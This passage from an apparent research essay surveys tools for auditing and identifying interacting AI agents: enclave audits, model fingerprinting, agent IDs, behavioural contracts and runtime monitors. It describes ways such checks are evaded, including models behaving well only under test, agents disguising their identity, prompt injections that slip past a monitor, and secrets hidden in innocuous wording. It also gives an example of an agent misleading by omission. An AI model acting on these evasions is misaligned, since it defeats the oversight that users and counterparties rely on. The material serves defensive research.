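Proofs have become much faster to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (2026) proves runs of a model with 32 billion weights in 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight per token, which is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though partly because of better hardware. At that rate, a 4,000-token negotiation would take roughly 60 to 100 seconds to prove. Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they could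 reveal something about the weights. FlashProve, which *Sable* uses for comparison, hides the weights and runs at a similar speed on a much larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

The commitment takes extra time for each new version of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured about 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for its largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

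### One confidential audit, step by step

Suppose the two developers want to know how often their models misunderstand each other about delivery dates. Secure hardware is the realistic choice for measuring this. The audit below extends the single-model design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) and borrows some details from Trask and colleagues.

1. **Everyone commits.** Each developer publishes a hash of its weights, each deployer a hash of its scaffold, and the auditor a hash of its tests and scoring code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) found that measuring a model with 7 to 9 billion weights takes about a minute. The deployers add random characters to their files first, so that a rival can't guess a short instruction and check the guess against the hash.

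2. **The parties agree on the results to release.** The program will run 300 negotiations and report how many ended in a deal, and in how many of those the two agents recorded different arrival dates. The developers supply fake models with the same inputs and outputs so that the auditor can write and try out its code.

3. **A neutral host starts the enclave.** The enclave creates a pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation report. Each party checks the report.

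4. **The parties upload their material.** They encrypt it so that only this enclave can read it. The enclave recomputes each hash and stops if one doesn't match the published version.

5. **The agents negotiate.** Each runs in its own sandbox without internet access, and the program passes messages between them. Deployers have to supply copies of any online tools, which makes the test somewhat less realistic.

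6. **The enclave signs the report.** It lists all the hashes and the result: say, 291 deals, 12 of them with conflicting dates. The host publishes it in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.

7. **The enclave shuts down.** The memory key disappears, and with it the enclave's copies of the weights, tests and transcripts.

The last step makes the 12 failures hard to investigate. The parties could agree beforehand to give each developer its own model's messages from failed deals, but even those messages would reveal something about the other model.

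The second step is difficult if the code that runs a model is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting a developer hide parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions. The hidden code could, for example, add two arrays of numbers but not open a network connection.

### What the pilots have achieved

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Their enclave, which had no graphics chip, produced 1.84 tokens per second. The uncompressed model produced 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Newer secure chips avoid most of that slowdown.

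OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public dataset in place of real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds. Preparing and approving the computation took most of the remaining time, and would presumably take longer with a third party.

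*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests of a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on one H100 GPU. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the testers couldn't see Gemini's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

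This still required a good deal of trust in Google. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't exactly reproduce part of the system software. AVERI may reasonably have preferred this to sending its prompts through Google's normal service, but a competitor putting its own weights into the same enclave would probably want a different host and verifier.

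Each of these pilots tested one model, so they provide no direct evidence about running two rivals' models together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that some secure auditing systems are possible but nobody has built them.

### Could the auditor look inside both models?

The auditor could tell from the two totals that 12 deals went wrong, but not why. To look for the cause, the auditor could train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) to estimate whether the model is treating 1 March as the day of arrival or of dispatch. Running a probe on each model during the same negotiation might show which message caused the misunderstanding. The auditor would need a separate probe for each model, because different models represent the same idea with different patterns of numbers.

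Probes may also help when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as a reason why evaluators need to look inside models.

The test with GLM-5.1 shows that an enclave can record activations from a very large model. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil provided the platform, report that secure hardware slowed this work by 33–38%. The full slowdown is larger, because that figure compares probing inside an enclave with probing outside one, and probing is itself slower than normal use. Graphics chips normally save time by replaying a recorded sequence of operations, but the replay skips the code that copies out activations. In the post's timings for another model, probing inside an enclave took nearly five times as long as normal use outside one.

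Sharing raw activations would reveal too much, because an auditor could use them to work out a model's weights. Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by tables of weights. If a table takes in 8,000 numbers at a time, an auditor who sees 8,000 sufficiently different inputs and the matching outputs can solve for all its weights. Each token provides one input and its output, so two or three negotiations of 4,000 tokens could be enough.

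A yes-or-no answer from each negotiation is much safer. Three hundred answers contain at most 300 bits, while the weights of a model like GLM-5.1 take up hundreds of gigabytes. But the answers could still expose smaller secrets. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find a seller's lowest price to the dollar within a range of $1,024, because each answer can halve the range. The parties would therefore have to approve the questions in advance and limit how many audits anyone can request.

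*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for taking such readings, with controls on what leaves the enclave. The paper describes the hardware as ready, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

Fixed questions also suit investigators badly, because one strange reading usually leads to another question. *INTCC* (2026) describes a basic conflict between attestation, which relies on fixed code, and interactive work. *Auditor in a box* explores one way around this, which is to put a language model in the enclave as the auditor. The model could read the whole negotiation, follow up on anything odd and write a short explanation. But written answers can leak secrets too. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* takes 8.6 seconds to check each answer for leaks, and another 29 seconds to reword it if it finds one.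 A check like this could still miss a secret deliberately hidden in ordinary wording.

An enclave holding both models could also help repair them. It could compute the gradient of the joint loss with respect to each model's weights and send each developer only the gradient for its own model. The developers could then adjust both models at the same time, which neither could do alone. The gradients would leak some information about the other model, and each developer would still have to agree to the change. None of the pilots attempted this.

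### Is the audited agent the one in use?

The signed report shows that models and scaffolds with particular hashes produced a particular result, but not that the seller will use them in a later deal rather than a cheaper agent or an updated model.

Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the deployed model in an enclave as well. Before the model starts, the enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the public log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. The same kind of statement could help a company identify an unknown agent.

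Large companies already run some consumer AI services in enclaves, including Google's Private AI Compute and a service from WhatsApp. Checking such a service takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's, not including the underlying secure computing platform.

Scaffolds are harder to attest than models because they change during use. Suppose that after one deal, a seller's agent saves a note that "delivery" means dispatch. Its weights and original instructions still match the audit, but its next negotiation may go differently. If the hash also covered the agent's memory, it would stop matching after the first deal. A deployer could wipe the memory before each negotiation, which would make the agent less useful, or the auditor could test the agent with many different memories but couldn't cover them all.

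A valid report can also give false reassurance if the tests were poor. If none of the auditor's 300 negotiations had an ambiguous delivery date, the enclave's report would correctly show no conflicts, but the servers could still arrive five days late.

Physical attacks are a bigger problem for deployment than for the audit. A neutral host can guard the machine during an audit, but a deployed agent may run on hardware that its developer or deployer controls, and that company may have a reason to forge the report.

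## Can anyone tell which model and developer lie behind an unknown agent?

Most agents that contact a company provide no signed report of what they run. Suppose an unfamiliar visitor uses the server seller's website to ask for a price on forty servers. The seller may want to know whether the visitor is a person or an agent and, if it is an agent, whom it acts for, who deployed it, and which model it runs on.

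The answers to these questions can be different companies, though people often merge the questions. The principal might be a logistics firm, the deployer a start-up and the developer Anthropic. The seller needs to know the principal to get paid, the deployer to complain about the agent's conduct, and the model to check for known problems when it interacts with the seller's own model. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open web, a company may not even know whether its counterparty is an AI.

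An agent can declare its identity, or others can infer some of it from the agent's behaviour. A declaration could in principle answer all four questions, but it depends on somebody's honesty. Inference mostly helps identify the model.

### What an agent can declare

Websites have long relied on the User-Agent string, a line of text in which a visitor's software names itself. Any program can copy another's line. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify a replacement known as Web Bot Auth. A working group at the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, took on the draft in September 2026. It works like this:

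1. The company behind an agent publishes a public key at a web address that it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then recognise, limit or block that address on later visits.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the request, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent with a bad record can also abandon its address and set up another.

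In its simplest form, the signature covers only the name of the website being visited. Anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also warn websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests have none. A companion IETF draft adds a card on which the signer can state its purpose and how many requests to expect.

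Registries list agents so that others can find them. According to Reid and colleagues, Project NANDA at MIT is building one that also records each agent's accuracy, punctuality and past incidents. These scores come from other agents' reports, so a group of agents could inflate each other's ratings.

Some researchers want much more detailed IDs. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, so that anyone about to deal with that instance could look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that such IDs could link an action to the agent's user, deployer and developer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares them to the numbers an operating system gives to running programs, which allow the system to restrict one program without stopping the rest.

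| | Is it an agent? | Who is the principal? | Who deployed it? | Which model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed web request** | Declares automation | No | Gives a web address | No |
| **A2A agent card in a registry** | Yes | No | Optional | No |
| **Full agent ID** | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last row describes proposals. Even a full ID would be only as reliable as whoever filled it in, since a deployer could name an expensive model but run a cheap one. Remote attestation could detect this, but few deployers offer it.

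### Inferring the model from its habits

Asking an agent which model it runs on doesn't work well. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models ten times each, and only 8% of the answers were exactly right. The answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash was always GPT-4o mini.

Fingerprinting infers the model from its habits instead. Yan and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about preferences, disguised as the puzzles that websites set to keep out bots. Asked to choose one of six African animals, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials. Claude Sonnet 5 picked it twice and the elephant 18 times. The method estimates the probability of an answer as

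(times chosen + 1) / (number of trials + number of options)

so that no answer counts as impossible. For the giraffe, this gives 21/26 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 3/26 for Sonnet 5, which makes the answer seven times as likely to come from the first model as from the second. The method multiplies these probabilities across all the questions and names the model with the highest product.

The method Yan and colleagues tested picked the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials after ten questions. They also tried it on four widely used agent programs, each running seven different models. Accuracy was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after thirty, and none of the agents refused to answer.

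Writing style can also identify the model behind an agent, at least from a short list of candidates. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) used features such as wording and punctuation to distinguish six models with 98% accuracy after a few turns of ordinary conversation. All six models were fairly small or old.

White and colleagues also trained a system to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. It scored a matching pair above a non-matching one 77% of the time with one conversation per agent and 94% of the time with 50 conversations per agent, compared with 50% for guessing. On real conversations with suspected scammers, the figure was 87%. This helps in investigating who deployed an agent, because a victim could link two scam accounts without knowing who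 owns either.

An agent's actions can also help reveal which model it runs on. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, placed a small script on web pages to record agents' clicks, scrolling and pauses while they shopped or looked things up. They tested 14 models and scored each one with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. Scores ranged from 96% for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks to 45% for the least recognisable on another. The average score rose from 27% after 10 recorded events to 72% after 100. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines browser behaviour with patterns in network traffic, and tries to distinguish whole agent systems rather than the models inside them.

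Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents small programming jobs and recorded whether they checked their edits, how they recovered from errors, and what they did when a test contradicted the instructions. From these records, the researchers identified the correct model out of 24 in 91–99% of cases, depending on the scaffold. LLMmap, a 2025 method based on replies to chosen prompts, was only 45–57% accurate on the same agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite an accuracy of over 95% for LLMmap in its original setting, so a method that works well on chat models may not work as well on agents.

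Wang and colleagues' method wouldn't help the server seller, because the tester has to run the scaffold on its own computer. It suits a deployer that wants to check whether its supplier is providing the model it pays for.

### What makes fingerprints less reliable

Most of the accuracy figures come from tests in which the true model was one of the candidates. New models keep appearing, so a fingerprinting system also has to detect models it has no record of. Yan and colleagues tested this with 20 registered models and 5 unregistered ones. At a setting meant to reject only 1% of answers from registered models, the system misidentified an unregistered model as a registered one about 20% of the time. A stricter setting cut this to 5.5% but lowered the share of registered models correctly identified from 99% to about 90%. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the success rates on registered and unregistered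 models averaged about 80%.

Adding a model to Yan and colleagues' list costs between about $4.50 and $17, so keeping up with public releases is affordable. Neighbouring versions can be hard to tell apart, though. With ten questions, the method mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6% of trials. A fine-tuned model may need its own fingerprint if the training changed its preferences enough, but outsiders often can't get a labelled copy to measure.

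Instructions and scaffolds cause larger errors. Sonnet 5 was easy to identify in most agent programs, but in OpenClaw accuracy was only 67.1% after ten answers, probably because OpenClaw warns its model not to trust outside content, which changes how the model answers. Twenty more answers raised accuracy to 96.5%. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers dropped to near chance on an unfamiliar scaffold, though training on both scaffolds brought the score back to 74–81%.

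Instructing an agent to disguise itself can make its model harder to identify, but retraining the classifier can reverse the effect. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told shopping agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure, the classifier's score fell from 91.7% to 44.3%. After they retrained it on agents with those instructions, the score rose to 95.5%. In a smaller test by Wang and colleagues, instructions to hide the model's identity lowered accuracy from 97% to 92% in one scaffold and had no effect in another.

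Paraphrasing mainly hurts methods that depend on exact text. Wang and colleagues made simple edits to agents' final replies, such as removing model names and tidying the spacing. The edits did not affect their own method, but an older one that compares text fell from 83% to 17%. White and colleagues found that their system was still useful after another model paraphrased every reply.

Many deployers route easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and how this affects identification is mostly unknown. Wang and colleagues tested only agents that used one model throughout. Yan and colleagues' formula also assumes that a single model gave all the answers. If two models share the work, the highest product could easily belong to only one of them, or to a third model that wasn't involved.

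### How often is a positive result right?

Even a good test for a model can mislead if few agents run on that model. Suppose 300 of a marketplace's 10,000 agents run on model X, and a test for X catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The test would flag 285 agents that run on X and 194 that don't, so about 40% of the flagged agents would be misidentified.

| | Number of agents | Flagged |
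|---|---|---|
| **On model X** | 300 | 285 |
| **On other models** | 9,700 | 194 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 479 |

Only 285 of the 479 flagged agents, about 59%, run on X. If the marketplace suspended all 479, it would shut out 194 agents by mistake. If half of all agents ran on X, about 98% of the agents flagged by the same test would run on X.

The marketplace could test the flagged agents again with new questions. If the errors are random, about 271 agents on X and only 4 others would be flagged both times. A second test would help much less if the errors have a stable cause, such as an unregistered model whose preferences resemble X's.

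These mistakes also make interaction effects harder to measure. Suppose agents on X misread the delivery date in 10% of their orders with a certain seller, and all other agents do so in 2%. The agents flagged as running on X would have an error rate of just under 7%, because many of them don't run on X. An investigator would underestimate the problem and might miss it in a small sample.

### Impersonation and models that nobody answers for

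Fingerprint tests are least reliable when someone is trying to defeat them. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed that a dishonest provider can cheaply train a weak model to pass as a stronger one in several common fingerprint tests. The tests are therefore better suited to finding honest mistakes than to catching fraud.

Declared identities have a similar weakness, because someone can steal the keys. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove the key from the published list, but a website may keep accepting it until the site next refreshes its copy of the list.

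If an abusive agent runs on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, the seller can correctly identify the model and still have nobody to hold responsible. The developer has no record of the conversation, doesn't know who downloaded that copy of the model, and can't switch it off. Whoever runs it may have rented a server under a false name.

Developers can plant a fingerprint in a model's weights before publishing them. In tests reported in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most of these fingerprints survived further training, and they also survived compression of the weights. A fingerprint can help a developer prove that a model descends from its own, but it doesn't identify who is running the copy.

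### Why the records don't join up

Four companies could each hold part of the explanation for the late server delivery. The buyer and the seller each have their own agent's messages, instructions and memory. Each model's developer may have a log of what the model read and wrote, filed under a customer's account. Neither developer's log necessarily mentions the other company. Without a shared reference number, an investigator would have to match four sets of records by time and wording.

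Agents are harder to identify when they delegate work to other agents. If the buyer's agent hires a second agent to find suppliers, and that one hires a third, the seller may see only the third. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that each agent's ID record which agent created it. Under Web Bot Auth, several parties can sign one request, and a later signature can cover an earlier one. This preserves evidence that the earlier signer took part, but not that it delegated the job or agreed to the result. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, lists accountability through chains of delegation as one of five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

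A partial fix would be to give every deal a random number that each company involved stores with its logs, along with the exact model version. The companies could keep the logs private until something went wrong. But the record would be incomplete if even one company kept no logs. If each of four companies independently had a 90% chance of keeping usable records, all four would have them only 66% of the time.

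Reid and colleagues also recommend that companies in a shared marketplace report incidents to each other. These reports would be much more useful if they named the models involved, since otherwise nobody could tell whether failures cluster around a particular pair.

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

If every agent had to name its model and principal, investigations would be easier, but so would some kinds of abuse. Yan and colleagues say an attacker could use their method, because a hostile website's operator who knows an agent's model can choose a prompt injection that works on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues add that a website could show false information to only one model, so that an auditor using another would see nothing wrong. The operator could also design pages that make an expensive model do a lot of unnecessary work at the user's expense. In a negotiation, a seller that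 recognised a weak bargaining model could hold out for a higher price.

For individuals, the greater danger is tracking. If someone's agent used the same ID to buy medicine, read political news and look for a new job, the websites could combine their records. Meunier and Major advise against keys that represent a particular person and against long-lived identifiers that aren't strictly necessary. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Compulsory IDs would mostly burden honest people, since a fraudster could run an open-weight model and lie about its identity.

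The main reply is that an agent can prove one fact without revealing the rest. Suppose a bank checks four facts about an agent: the principal's name, the deployer's name, the model and the spending limit. The bank adds random characters to each fact, hashes each one separately and signs the list of hashes. The agent shows a seller the signed list, the spending limit and the random characters added to that limit. The seller recomputes the limit's hash and finds it on the list, but learns nothing about the other three facts. If the deal is fraudulent, a court can order the bank to name the principal.

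This seems a good answer to the worry about tracking, provided that the bank issues a fresh list for each purchase, because a reused list would itself work as a tracking number. But the scheme gives the bank a sensitive database and some power over who can use an agent. Web Bot Auth offers nothing similar, since Meunier and Major leave anonymous authentication out of scope.

Keeping the model secret gives users only limited protection against targeted attacks, because a website can often work out the model anyway. Yan and colleagues' questions need only one to three visits, and whoever runs the agent pays the few cents it costs to answer them. The principal's identity is much harder to infer and more worth hiding.

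The rules could also depend on what the agent is doing. Chan considers IDs most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people. On that basis, a marketplace could require agents that place orders to prove they have a known deployer, but let agents that only read product pages stay anonymous.

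## Could agents be combined safely through contracts on their behaviour?

A seller that can't tell which model a buyer's agent runs on could ask for a promise about how the agent will behave. Engineers already combine parts from different companies in this way. Each part comes with an assume-guarantee contract, which states how the part will behave if its surroundings meet certain conditions. If the contracts are compatible, engineers can draw conclusions about the whole system after checking each part separately. These contracts are technical specifications, and breaking one has no legal consequences in itself.

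### What a component promises

*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) presents a theory developed with car and aircraft makers in mind. These firms had started buying whole subsystems from competing suppliers, and they found some errors only when they put the subsystems together, which caused delays and extra costs.

A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of possible histories, or "runs", in which the surroundings behave as assumed, and G is the set of runs in which the component keeps its promise. A component M, treated as the set of runs it allows, satisfies the contract if

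M ∩ A ⊆ G

An agent satisfies its contract if it keeps its promise whenever the contract's assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the agent. Suppose a seller's agent promises to ship within two days, assuming the buyer gives a valid address. If the address is wrong, the agent can ship late, or never, and still satisfy its contract.

One contract can replace another if it assumes no more and promises no less. A seller that switches to a new model could therefore check its agent against the existing contract instead of repeating its tests with every buyer, as long as the contract covers everything the buyers care about.

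### Putting two contracts together

In the simplest case, only one component relies on the other. If the buyer's agent always satisfies A, and the seller's agent guarantees P whenever its surroundings satisfy A, then the two together guarantee P. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that this rule doesn't support circular reasoning, in which each component relies on the other.

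Benveniste and colleagues give a more general rule. They first rewrite each promise as "G holds or A fails", which doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. The combined contract is then

G = G<sub>1</sub> ∩ G<sub>2</sub>

A = (A<sub>1</sub> ∩ A<sub>2</sub>) ∪ not (G<sub>1</sub> ∩ G<sub>2</sub>)

The combined contract includes both components' promises. The second part of its assumption, A, covers runs that break a promise, which can't happen if both components satisfy their contracts. The outside world therefore has to meet both components' assumptions only in runs that the components could produce together. Benveniste and colleagues prove that if each component satisfies its own contract, the pair satisfies the combined one. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) later set out a broader theory of contracts.

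This rule gives only a weak guarantee when the components rely on each other. Suppose the buyer promises P<sub>1</sub> if the seller keeps P<sub>2</sub>, and the seller promises P<sub>2</sub> if the buyer keeps P<sub>1</sub>. The rule rewrites these promises as "P<sub>1</sub> holds or P<sub>2</sub> fails" and "P<sub>2</sub> holds or P<sub>1</sub> fails". Both statements are true when P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> hold, but also when both fail.

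### Why the circular case needs an argument over time

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two tiny programs to show when circular promises work. One program repeatedly copies the value of *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*. Both values start at 0.

Suppose two programs each copy the other's value, and both values start at 0. If each program's contract guarantees that its value will always be 0, assuming the other's is, both guarantees hold because neither program ever has anything but a 0 to copy. Now suppose each contract guarantees that the program's value will eventually be 1, assuming the other's eventually is. Both programs satisfy these contracts too, but their values stay at 0 forever.

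"Always 0" is a safety property, which means that a program can break it only at some particular moment. "Eventually 1" has no such moment, since the program could always deliver later. For safety properties, induction over time shows that the circular promises hold:

1. Both promises hold at the start.
2. If both have held up to step *n*, then both assumptions have held up to step *n*, so both programs keep their promises at step *n* + 1.
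3. Both promises therefore hold at every step.

The second step works only if each promise lasts at least one step longer than its assumption. Abadi and Lamport warn that a plain "if A, then G" is too weak, because it would excuse a seller who broke a promise on Monday if the buyer broke one that Friday. Their earlier paper, *Composing Specifications*, called this kind of reasoning circular and not always valid. The inductive argument is older still, and *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites a 1981 version by Misra and Chandy.

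### A contract for the server deal

Suppose the buyer's agent always bids 90% of the seller's last asking price, and the seller's agent treats a bid as a sign of demand and asks for 130% of it. Each round multiplies the price by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. An opening price of $500 a server would reach about $2,400 after ten rounds, in the same kind of loop that drove up the price of the book about flies. The two owners could prevent this, and the confusion over delivery dates, with four promises:

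| | Assumes about earlier messages | Promises about its next message |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer, on price** | Nothing | Bids at most $550 |
| **Seller, on price** | Every bid was at most $550 | Asks at most $715 |
| **Buyer, on dates** | Every date from the seller was an arrival date | Any date it gives is an arrival date |
| **Seller, on dates** | Every date from the buyer was an arrival date | Any date it gives is an arrival date |

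The price promises aren't circular, because the buyer's $550 cap doesn't depend on any assumption about the seller. The buyer can enforce it with one line of ordinary code. The seller asks 130% of the last bid, so it can rely on that cap to keep its own price at or below $715. Bids rise from $450 to $526.50 and then stay at $550, while asking prices rise from $500 to $585, $684.45 and finally $715.

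The promises about dates are circular, but the reasoning is still sound because they are safety properties. No earlier message can release the agent that gives the first date from its promise, so that date must be an arrival date, and by induction so must every later one. Neither owner needs to see the other's model or instructions to check this.

The contract doesn't guarantee a deal. Under these rules, the buyer keeps offering $550 and the seller keeps asking for $715 until somebody stops them. It wouldn't help if each agent promised to agree eventually, provided the other did, because both could wait forever. A deadline would help, because an agent that promises to accept or walk away by its twentieth message either does so or breaks its promise with that message.

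### Promises that usually hold

These proofs assume that a component either satisfies its contract or doesn't. A language model might keep a promise a thousand times and then break it. Suppose each of the two agents takes 200 turns and breaks its promise with probability 0.001 on each one. That makes 400 chances for a breach, and if breaches are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.999<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.33

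About a third of deals would therefore include a breach, even though each agent behaves correctly on 99.9% of its turns.

Breaches may well not be independent. One confusing message could cause an agent to go wrong on many later turns, or cause both agents to go wrong at once. If breaches came in bursts of ten at the same average rate, only about 4% of deals would include any, but those deals would go much worse. If nothing is assumed about independence, the probability that a deal includes a breach could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the breaches coincided, to 40%, if no deal had more than one.

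If the rate of 0.001 is right, the true probability of a breach can't be much higher than 33%. An error in that rate could raise it much more. If an unusual or hostile counterparty increased the rate to 0.005, the probability of a breach would be about 87%, assuming independence.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts that require an agent to keep its hard rules for a whole session with at least a stated probability, and to recover from milder lapses within a set number of steps. In a chain of five agents, if each keeps its contract 95% of the time and each of the four handoffs works 98% of the time, the whole chain works about 71% of the time. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which Bhardwaj expected for agents from different providers.

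Six months later, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks. One agent handed work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had kept its contract. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small. The table shows the results for three different models as the second agent.

| Second agent's model | Both fail, if independent | Both actually failed | Share of tasks with any failure where both failed |
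|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small** | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90% |
| **Ministral 8B, same developer** | 19.9% | 38.2% | 74% |
| **Gemma 3 12B, different developer** | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79% |

Using a different model made failures less closely linked, but choosing one from a different developer had no consistent further effect. The 74% figure is lower than the 79% at least partly because Ministral is weaker and often failed alone. In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also spoil the second agent's work, but the researchers found similar links when agents worked separately. The models were small and failed around 40% of the time, so stronger models may behave differently.

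When every agent has to succeed, it helps if they tend to fail on the same tasks. Two copies of Mistral Small both succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with the 38% expected if they failed independently. Shared failures are harmful when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes, because the checker tends to fail on the same tasks.

Separate tests of each agent can give a minimum reliability for the group without assuming independence, but that minimum may be too low to be useful. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, each might fail on a different quarter of the tasks, so the guaranteed minimum for all four succeeding together is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a more useful figure by also measuring how often agents succeed on the same tasks. For one group of four, measurements of pairs gave a minimum of 25%, and adding measurements of groups of three raised it to 41%. The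 observed rate was 53%. These measurements require running all the agents on the same tasks, so contracts of this kind don't remove the need for companies to test together.

There is also mathematical work on probabilistic components, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) includes a circular rule. But this work applies to components whose states and transitions somebody has written down, and nobody has such a description of a large language model.

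### Software that enforces the promise

A company can also enforce a contract outside the model. The model may still propose a forbidden action, but a monitor in the scaffold blocks it, so the agent as a whole keeps its promise. ContrAgent, described by Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, works like this:

1. **Someone writes the rules.** One example allows refunds only after approval and only up to $42. A language model can draft such rules from a policy document for a person to review.
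2. **Software turns each rule into a small state machine.** The machine keeps track of the facts that matter, such as whether anyone has approved the refund.
3. **The monitor checks each action before it happens.** If the agent tries to refund $50, the monitor blocks the refund and explains which rule it would break.
4. **The monitor checks for unfinished duties.** If the agent promised to send a confirmation and hasn't, the monitor reminds it at the end of the session, and records a breach if it still doesn't.

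ContrAgent tracks assumptions separately from promises, so its records show whether the agent or its surroundings failed. That could help settle who is liable after an accident.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service tasks with written procedures, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | 91% | 32% |
| **Rules in the prompt** | 64% | 94% |
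| **Second model judges each action** | 24% | 98% |
| **ContrAgent** | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is encouraging for markets with many developers, because the same rules can work whichever model an agent uses. But the monitor can't make a model more capable, and the share of permitted tasks completed fell to 68%. The tasks also came with unusually explicit procedures. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent was developed from that company's software.

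The monitor did less well against prompt injection. In recordings of attacks on 22 models, it would have cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent took no harmful action through a tool. Some of these attacks only changed what the agent wrote in its reply. That is a serious gap for negotiation, where an agent can do a lot of damage just by what it writes.

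Other systems cover different kinds of rules:

- *Soteria* (2026) can require an agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it.
- Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, checks whether a tool still matches the version that the company approved. It caught all 35 faults in a test and didn't block any of the 10 safe cases, but Gupta invented all 45 cases.
- Bhardwaj's monitor adds less than 10 milliseconds per action. Over 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents followed 88–100% of their hard rules. Bhardwaj also reports that it found five to seven milder lapses per session that agents without contracts missed, though those agents presumably had nothing to detect them with.

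None of these experiments combined contracts for agents from two companies, and Xiao and colleagues leave the composition of agents' contracts to future work. There is decent evidence that enforcement works for single agents, but support for the composition rules in language-model agents is still mostly theoretical.

### Can a contract require honesty?

A monitor can check whether a bid is above $550, but not whether a seller is "honest". The owners could replace "honest" with narrower promises, such as that every stock figure matches the warehouse's records. But a seller's agent could keep those promises and still mislead. It might truthfully say that two other buyers had asked about the servers that morning, without mentioning that both had decided not to buy.

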